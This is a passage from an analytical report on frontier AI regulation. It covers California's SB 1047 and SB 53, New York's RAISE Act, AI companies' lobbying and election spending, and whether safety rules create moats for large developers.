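One clause might still have favoured incumbents. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The leading companies' practices could thus have become the legal standard, much as Dickinson fears. But the clause would also have put any leading company that fell behind its peers at legal risk. Anthropic hopes a race to the top will put similar pressure on companies without a law. The bill also tried to limit capture by requiring a nine-member board to approve the state's regulations and barring anyone with a financial interest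 in a regulated company from sitting on it.

### The August amendments

Wiener agreed to a long list of changes on 15 August 2024. Anthropic (2024) had asked for many of them in a letter of 23 July, and Andreessen Horowitz had attacked some of the same provisions in a letter of 2 August. The table combines both letters with a summary by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

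| Subject | Before | After | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Available even if no harm had occurred | Only for harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency takes over its main tasks | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Company statements | Signed under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
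| Fine-tuning | A computing limit that officials could change | No duties below $10 million, permanently | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Test plans | Specific tests set out before training | Specific tests recorded before release | Anthropic |
| Protocols | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions | Anthropic |
| Prices | Uniform prices for AI models and cloud computing | Removed | Anthropic, start-ups and other large companies |

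Most of these changes weakened the bill, but the permanent fine-tuning limit mainly helped small developers. The pricing change is the most suspicious. Requiring AI and cloud companies to charge uniform prices might have protected small customers from getting worse terms than large ones. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, argued that the rule had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. It was right about the first point, but the rule was one of the few in the bill aimed at market power. Calvin reports that start-ups complained about the rule too, so this is only weak evidence of self-dealing.

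Wiener refused some of Anthropic's other requests. The company wanted 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, no customer checks by cloud companies, and narrower protection for whistleblowers. The bill's audit requirements became stricter, because the state could now write binding rules for auditors.

The final text of SB 1047 allowed penalties for an imminent threat, and the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred. Anthropic complained about that remaining power in August. Press reports exaggerated how much the amendments limited the attorney general. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

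### Who opposed it and who supported it

The amendments won over few of the bill's opponents. Six days after the amendments, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier models. It argued that states lacked the expertise to deal with biological or nuclear weapons, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but did not say that any particular duty was unworkable.

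OpenAI cited the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023 as evidence that the federal government was already acting. It also named three bills in Congress that it supported, which would have put the government's AI Safety Institute on a firmer footing, widened access to computing for research, and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have restricted a frontier developer, and the second might have helped OpenAI's future rivals. OpenAI used these pledges and bills to argue against a binding state law a year after Altman had asked for licences.

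Meta had written in June to complain that no benchmarks existed for the tests the bill required and that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told legislators in a letter that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 130 founders, who warned that vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports both letters and Wiener's objection to the founders' claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The perjury clause applied only to people who lied to the state, and the August amendments removed it.

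Trade groups asked for a veto too. NetChoice (2024) called the harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that safety rules were critical but thought no amendment could fix the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest version of the moat argument. In a letter, the firm wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, "to the benefit of big tech". But it also wrote that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill, which suggests that most of the largest companies did not see it as an advantage.

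The firm's figures on start-ups were weak as well. It wrote that even early-stage companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors. A company can raise that much without spending it all on a single model. The firm also cited three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a sign that the law would soon cover many start-ups. The three came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 3 × 10²⁵ was the threshold for fine-tuning, not for training a new model.

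Y Combinator's letter made a better complaint about open models. Most of the founders who signed it would never have trained a covered model, but many built their products on free models such as Meta's Llama. Even after the amendments, Meta would have had to take reasonable care about what other people's modified copies might do. If it had stopped publishing its largest models as a result, start-ups would have had to buy from the closed developers. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Chinese companies took the lead in open models anyway after the veto, so his prediction is little help in judging what the bill would have done.

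The bill's supporters were a mixed group. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough for the law to cover, called it a "tough call" but said California should probably pass it. Fortune (2024) described his support as unexpected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, while the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, valued its whistleblower protections. According to The Markup, he said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, which he regarded as a breach of safety rules. He thought the bill would have prevented the release or prompted an employee to report it.

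### Whether Anthropic opposed the bill

Some later accounts list Anthropic among the bill's opponents. For example, Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company "publicly opposed" SB 1047 and then endorsed a far weaker law. Describing Anthropic as an opponent is accurate for July 2024 but not for August.

In the July letter, Anthropic said it did not support the bill in its current form. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its changes, and said it might or might not if they made only some. Its main proposal was to let each company write its own safety plan, and to punish a company only if it was dishonest about the plan, it failed to implement the plan, or a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the company would share the liability.

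Anthropic opposed the original bill and mildly favoured the final, amended version, without ever formally endorsing it. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He added that the company was not certain of this, listed the requests that Wiener had refused, and did not ask Newsom to sign.

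Anthropic still did a good deal to weaken the bill. Its deterrence proposal has a gap, since a company that contributes to mass casualties may not have enough money to pay the damages, and a lawsuit afterwards can't undo the deaths. Anthropic argued that safety practices were too new for officials to prescribe and that it had found its own policy full of ambiguities when first applying it. That is a fair reason to leave the content of the plans open, but a weaker one for removing penalties when a company was plainly careless and by luck caused no harm.

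### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Although the bill had grown weaker over the summer, more senators voted against it. Members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, had also opposed it.

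Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California might have to act without Congress. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and computation instead of the danger they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

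Newsom had reason to object to a size limit based on computation, as Ball's example of the first reasoning models suggests. But that limit also spared small companies. A law that followed his reasoning and covered dangerous models of every size would have been harder on start-ups than SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Pelosi nevertheless thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate. The veto message did not mention start-ups or open-source software, and the veto also spared Google, Meta and OpenAI a law they had all opposed.

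### The laws that followed

Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Li and two others, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote the report's main ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

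| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
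| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of training computation cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. The 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had sought without success in 2024, became law. SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the cost of the model, while SB 53's are capped at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its reported revenue in August 2026.

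Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. A company that publishes a safety plan must now follow it or risk a penalty. But the company may rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law enforces whatever standard the company currently sets itself. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

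KQED reported at the time that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. OpenAI and Meta did not endorse it before it passed, but responded favourably after Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations remained critical. KQED expressed the sceptical view in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In New York, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained in June 2025 that the first version of the RAISE Act was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the version that Hochul signed, while asking for a federal law.

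SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws' costs could hold back smaller developers, but the revenue limit exempts nearly all of them from the main duties.

### Moat, cover or compromise

The simple moat theory fits SB 1047 poorly. The bill applied only to the most expensive models, and three of the companies most likely to build them tried to stop it. Anthropic, the one leading developer that came to favour SB 1047, acknowledged that the bill would burden companies like itself and largely exempt smaller ones.

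A more careful version of the theory could still be true, because SB 1047 relied on lawsuits instead of licences. Licensing can keep rivals out of the market, while liability mostly threatens companies with enough money to be worth suing. A large developer could therefore sensibly fight the bill and still welcome a licensing agency. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the threat of lawsuits was the real cause of the backlash, because "liability is alien to tech". But OpenAI did not ask for federal licensing in its 2024 letter to Wiener, which was a good opportunity to do so if it wanted a licensing moat.

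The theory that companies use safety talk as cover fits OpenAI, Google and Meta much better. In May 2024 all three promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and within three months they were fighting a bill that would have made such frameworks compulsory. They had reasons to dislike the rest of the bill, so this alone does not show that the promises were insincere. OpenAI and Meta gave stronger evidence of their motives when they accepted SB 53 after lawmakers dropped the audits, the liability and the ban on dangerous releases. This suggests that they objected less to writing a safety plan than to having anyone else judge it.

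Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In August 2024 it warned Newsom that if a law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which has small fines and no new liability for catastrophes, and criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". That was an odd description of the amended SB 1047, since Anthropic had told Newsom in its letter that each company would decide the details of its safety plan.

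A critic can say that the company praised the stronger law when a veto was likely and the weaker one when it was about to pass. The endorsement could also have been an ordinary compromise. Newsom had just shown that he would veto a law that included liability, and Wiener, who had no AI company to protect, settled for the same weaker bill.

Anthropic's later actions help to separate these explanations. In its August 2024 letter, it predicted that stricter, more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Twenty-two months later, Amodei proposed compulsory outside tests and a government power to block releases. If Anthropic had supported SB 53 only to hold off something stronger, it would have had little reason to reopen the question so soon. The letter had tied stricter rules to better-established safety practices, but Anthropic admitted in 2026 that its tests often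 gave no clear answer, so the growing danger seems to have persuaded it more than progress in testing did.

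## What companies lobbied for and paid for

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a public letter. Companies also lobby in private, and what they ask for there is often a better guide to what they want. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain records of some of OpenAI's private lobbying from the European Commission.

### OpenAI in Brussels

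The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties, such as human oversight, on systems that it classes as high-risk. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that general-purpose systems would automatically be classed as high-risk. An official told Perrigo that OpenAI did not explain what good regulation would look like.

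OpenAI responded that September with a seven-page white paper, which argued that GPT-3 by itself "is not a high-risk system", although customers might put it to high-risk uses. It opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or pictures could pass for human work, and said the Act's labelling rules were enough. It wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. It also asked that developers be allowed to make safety updates to a model without first going through a long official assessment.

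The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of this. It left out the amendment and created a separate category for powerful general-purpose models, with a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is unclear how much difference OpenAI made.

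The contrast with Altman's public statements is also less direct than it looks. OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before he asked the Senate for licences, and two months before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed out that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and the company could have changed its mind as its models improved. However, in May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate for a new American law, Altman still had many criticisms of the European one, which was nearly finished. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, and then withdrew the warning.

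Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use a model for a risky purpose, which are often smaller than the company that built it. This would create a different moat from the one Howard feared. A start-up that used GPT-3 to screen job applicants would be responsible for a model whose training it could not inspect, while the model's developer would have few duties. The final Act, adopted in 2024, put some duties on the developers of general-purpose models, so the companies got only part of what they wanted.

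Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now read the white paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI had described its own safeguards as industry-leading but objected when legislators proposed making such safeguards a legal minimum. One would expect this behaviour from a company that uses safety talk as cover.

### Requests to the White House

In early 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI responded with the March letter in which it recommended banning DeepSeek's models. It also asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, and to protect their ability to train on copyrighted work. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It warned that export controls could burden American cloud companies, and argued that developers should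 not be held responsible for their customers' misuse. Meta emphasized the benefits of open-weight models and wanted the government to confirm that training on public data was lawful.

Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips, more government capacity to test models for national security risks, better security at AI companies, and a large expansion of electricity supply, but it did not ask for preemption.

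None of the four companies asked for licensing, which Altman had proposed two years earlier. Their requests often helped their businesses in ways unrelated to safety rules. The proposed ban on DeepSeek fits Stigler's account of industries seeking measures against substitute products. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although many people with no stake in Anthropic support the controls on security grounds.

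### The fight over state laws

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

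Later that year, supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 that asked Congress to override state laws the administration considered burdensome.

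Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of rules would hurt start-ups most. That is a reasonable argument against laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can cover very small companies, but a poor one against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt nearly all small developers from their main duties. Removing those two laws without a federal replacement would mostly relieve frontier developers. A company that wanted a moat might seek preemption as a step towards one strict federal law, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not ask for such a law in 2025. Their position fits the complaint that large companies want weak rules much better than the charge that they want regulation as a moat.

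Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in October that preempting state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become politically untenable (*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also alarmed supporters of SB 53 by sending subpoenas to several non-profit groups that had criticised it, while Elon Musk was suing the company over its change from a non-profit structure. One of the groups was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

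Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was involved. He noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and said questions about its role were therefore a normal part of the lawsuit. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk, but it is a weaker reason to ask about SB 53, which had no direct bearing on OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Even if OpenAI did not intend to intimidate anyone, a small group has to pay a lawyer to answer such a demand, and the next group may hesitate to sponsor a bill.

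### Money for lobbying and elections

Companies that lobby the US government have to disclose their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues other than AI, spent about $26 million in 2025. Companies have to list the bills they lobbied on but not which side they took, so the totals don't show whether a company was asking for stricter or weaker rules.

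Election money is more revealing. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), described a plan to punish legislators who pushed for state rules. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The largest donations appear in election filings, Anthropic's own announcements and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics.

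| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a non-profit | $20 million in February 2026 and $20 million in July |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PACs | $1 million |

Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI, but he and his wife gave their own money. Their giving was still not entirely separate from the company, since Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found Leading the Future. They also report that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected, which gives some support to Amodei's claim that frontier developers have to care what their employees think.

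Anthropic (2026) said in July that Public First Action could use Anthropic's two gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. Bloomberg Government had nevertheless reported the February gift under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The condition matters less than it seems to, because a group that receives $40 million for education can spend more of its other donations on elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million of the more than $80 million raised by the end of June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the company also formed a committee, AnthroPAC, in April. Anthropic's employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to the committee,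 which was set up to support candidates of both parties.

In its July statement, Anthropic repeated Amodei's June call for outside tests and a government power to block releases, and asked for civil penalties for unsafe practices. It also asked for tighter export controls and action against rivals who train on the outputs of American models. The tests, blocking power and penalties would bind Anthropic itself, and a company that only wanted to appear safe would have little reason to spend $40 million promoting them. They could still create a moat, for the reasons Lonsdale gave when he criticised this kind of funding. The export controls and the action against rivals would mainly burden Anthropic's competitors.

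Totals depend on what each source counts. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few leading figures had given more than $180 million to political groups by September. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent much less, $79 million, on races for Congress. Gage, using a different tracker, counts $72.3 million up to 6 November. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, more than the $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side, which opposes regulation and had richer donors.

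### What the money bought

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. As a New York legislator, he had written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent most of the rest supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

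After that, the network became cautious. In February it planned to spend $125 million that year, but by mid-October it had spent $28.4 million. Sledge calculated in late October that 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It backed candidates in three competitive general-election races, and all three lost, including the Republican Darline Graham, on whom it spent $4.8 million in South Carolina's Senate race.

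A super PAC can claim a high success rate by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The election was not clearly a victory for supporters of regulation. Democrats won control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Public First backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, but most of its Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial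 or major factor in their vote. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was probably right about that year's elections, but a super PAC can also influence legislators it never advertises against. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and no tracker would record that decision.

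### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews with experts, held in January and February 2024, before Leading the Future existed. Experts named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence in only four interviews, although another interviewee expected them to become one. The most common answers were agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, including private meetings, dinners and panels, which came up in 13. Experts mentioned influence through academia in ten interviews, and the news media and the high status of technology executives in seven each.

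The interviewees said a company may set the agenda by inviting officials to a workshop on the risks it would like them to discuss, or by publishing a voluntary policy that then becomes the starting point for a law. Some steer the discussion towards technical details, where they know far more than the legislators. In academia, a company can gain influence without paying anyone to change their mind, by funding researchers who already agree with it or giving them computing power that universities cannot afford.

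Only three interviewees talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted the moat theory. One thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer gave a more plausible version: a large company asks the government to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. This resembles the good-faith moat described at the start.

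Interviews like these are useful for finding out how influence might work, but they cannot measure it. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and a channel that 15 people mention may matter less than one that few outsiders see. Interviewees also usually cannot tell whether a meeting changed a law. The researchers define capture as industry influence that produces a result against the public interest, but their interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would not all have recognised the same result as capture. The researchers also say that companies often support regulation more in public than in private, but one of the two articles they cite for this is Perrigo's, so the paper adds little independent support for the claim.

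American agencies usually invite written comments when they consider a rule, and well-resourced companies might swamp officials with technical material that only they can produce. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with AI. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and had 2,664 left after removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

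Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. Governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in a comment of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, and 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed.

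This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research in public comments. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the category covers every kind of business, and the few companies that train the largest models may behave differently. The study also could not test whether comments changed any rule, since many of the proposals never became rules. A company whose executives can meet officials in person may not need to cite research. OpenAI, for example, made its case in Brussels through a meeting and a seven-page document.

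## Do safety rules keep smaller developers out?

Lobbying records show what companies asked for, but a rule can shut out small developers even if nobody wanted it to. Whether it does depends partly on what compliance costs, which developers have to pay, and how much money they have. The best evidence that a rule shuts them out would be a fall in the number of new companies after it took effect. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, so for now that kind of evidence has to come from other laws.

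Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, instead of the $2 million in the earlier example. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 million and 0.05 per cent for one with $10 billion. If legislators exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, the heaviest burden is 1 per cent, for a company with exactly $500 million.

The exemption gives companies a reason to stay just below the limit. A company with revenue of $499 million that wins another $2 million of business has to pay $5 million in compliance costs. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $25 million of new revenue to cover the bill. A slow-growing company might therefore turn customers away. But a start-up that doubles its revenue every year would add $25 million in less than a month, and few investors would want it to stop growing.

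Regulation in general seems to cost medium-sized companies the most per employee. According to Fortune (2024), American firms with about 500 employees spend 47 per cent more per employee on compliance than small firms and 18 per cent more than large ones. Exemptions help small firms enter a market but make it harder for them to grow, while large firms can afford specialists who handle compliance more efficiently.

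### Where legislators draw the line

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Affiliated companies' revenue counts too, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so a developer cannot avoid these duties by splitting into smaller companies. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue limit at $100 million.

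A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue limit has lighter duties. It must publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same two thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Act does not apply to companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

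New York's legislators had first chosen a different test, whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computation for training. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes that this test would have covered companies with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The American Innovators Network's *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, a campaign page against the bill, objected that spending would count towards the $100 million over a model's whole life, so start-ups would end up with the same burdens as the largest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a third test, annual spending of more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

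Four invented companies show how much the choice matters.

| Company | SB 53's main duties | RAISE Act's first version | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells $50 million a year of software that runs on another company's model | No | No | No |
| Has no sales, but spent $150 million of its $400 million research budget training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | No | Yes | No |
| Has the same budget and model, and sales of $600 million | Yes | Yes | No |
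| Has sales of $10 billion and a research budget of $5 billion, but no model above 10²⁶ operations | No | No | Yes |

The second company is the hardest case, because critics want to protect newcomers like it, yet its model could still be dangerous. The $5 million in the example would add only about 3 per cent to the cost of the company's training run, so the full duties would probably not have kept it out.

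Companies have a stronger incentive to stay below a computing threshold than below a revenue limit, because cutting a training run by 5 per cent may barely affect the model, while giving up 5 per cent of sales hurts the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the computing total should include the computation that generates artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point. Different states might give different answers, and officials who suspected companies of manipulating the total might audit their training practices, which would burden companies without making anyone safer.

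### When training gets cheaper

As Ball warned, a fixed computing threshold covers more developers as computation gets cheaper. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the cost of a training run at SB 53's threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. At the time, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly passed it. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found that about 30 publicly available models had passed the European threshold by April 2025, and only two had passed 10²⁶.

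To forecast how fast these numbers would grow, Kumar and Manning projected the total computation that companies would use for AI, which they expected to roughly quadruple each year, and divided it among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶, with a range of 45 to 148 for the second figure. One company may release several of these models. The counts also include models offered only in China, which European and American rules would not reach.

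A threshold can instead move with the frontier. If a rule applied only to models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Smaller developers would no longer be covered as the leaders moved ahead. But a model would also escape regulation because somebody else had built a bigger one, without becoming any less dangerous.

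The forecast assumed that computation would continue to distinguish the leading models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cast doubt on this in December by disclosing that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that many took considerably fewer, and that the operation count includes the later stages of training. A commenter there noted that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold, since Kaplan said only "most".

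If Anthropic's smaller models fall below SB 53's threshold for training computation, the company still has to publish a safety framework, but neither the framework nor the law's reports have to cover those models. A rival that catches up by using computation more efficiently may have no obligations under the law, however much it sells. The threshold is therefore a poor moat, because it favours efficient newcomers, and a worse safety measure than legislators expected. Legislators could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations without much harm to small developers, as long as they kept the revenue limit.

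In California, only the legislature can make that change. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. An earlier draft let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer, but not to cover companies that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier. Legislators removed this power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York gives its regulators direct authority to make rules under the RAISE Act, which may let the state adapt faster.

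### What compliance costs

The $5 million in the example is probably too high for a transparency law. Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower protections. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws that passed match what the industry already does, while stricter bills failed. So the extra cost to companies that already publish safety frameworks is presumably small.

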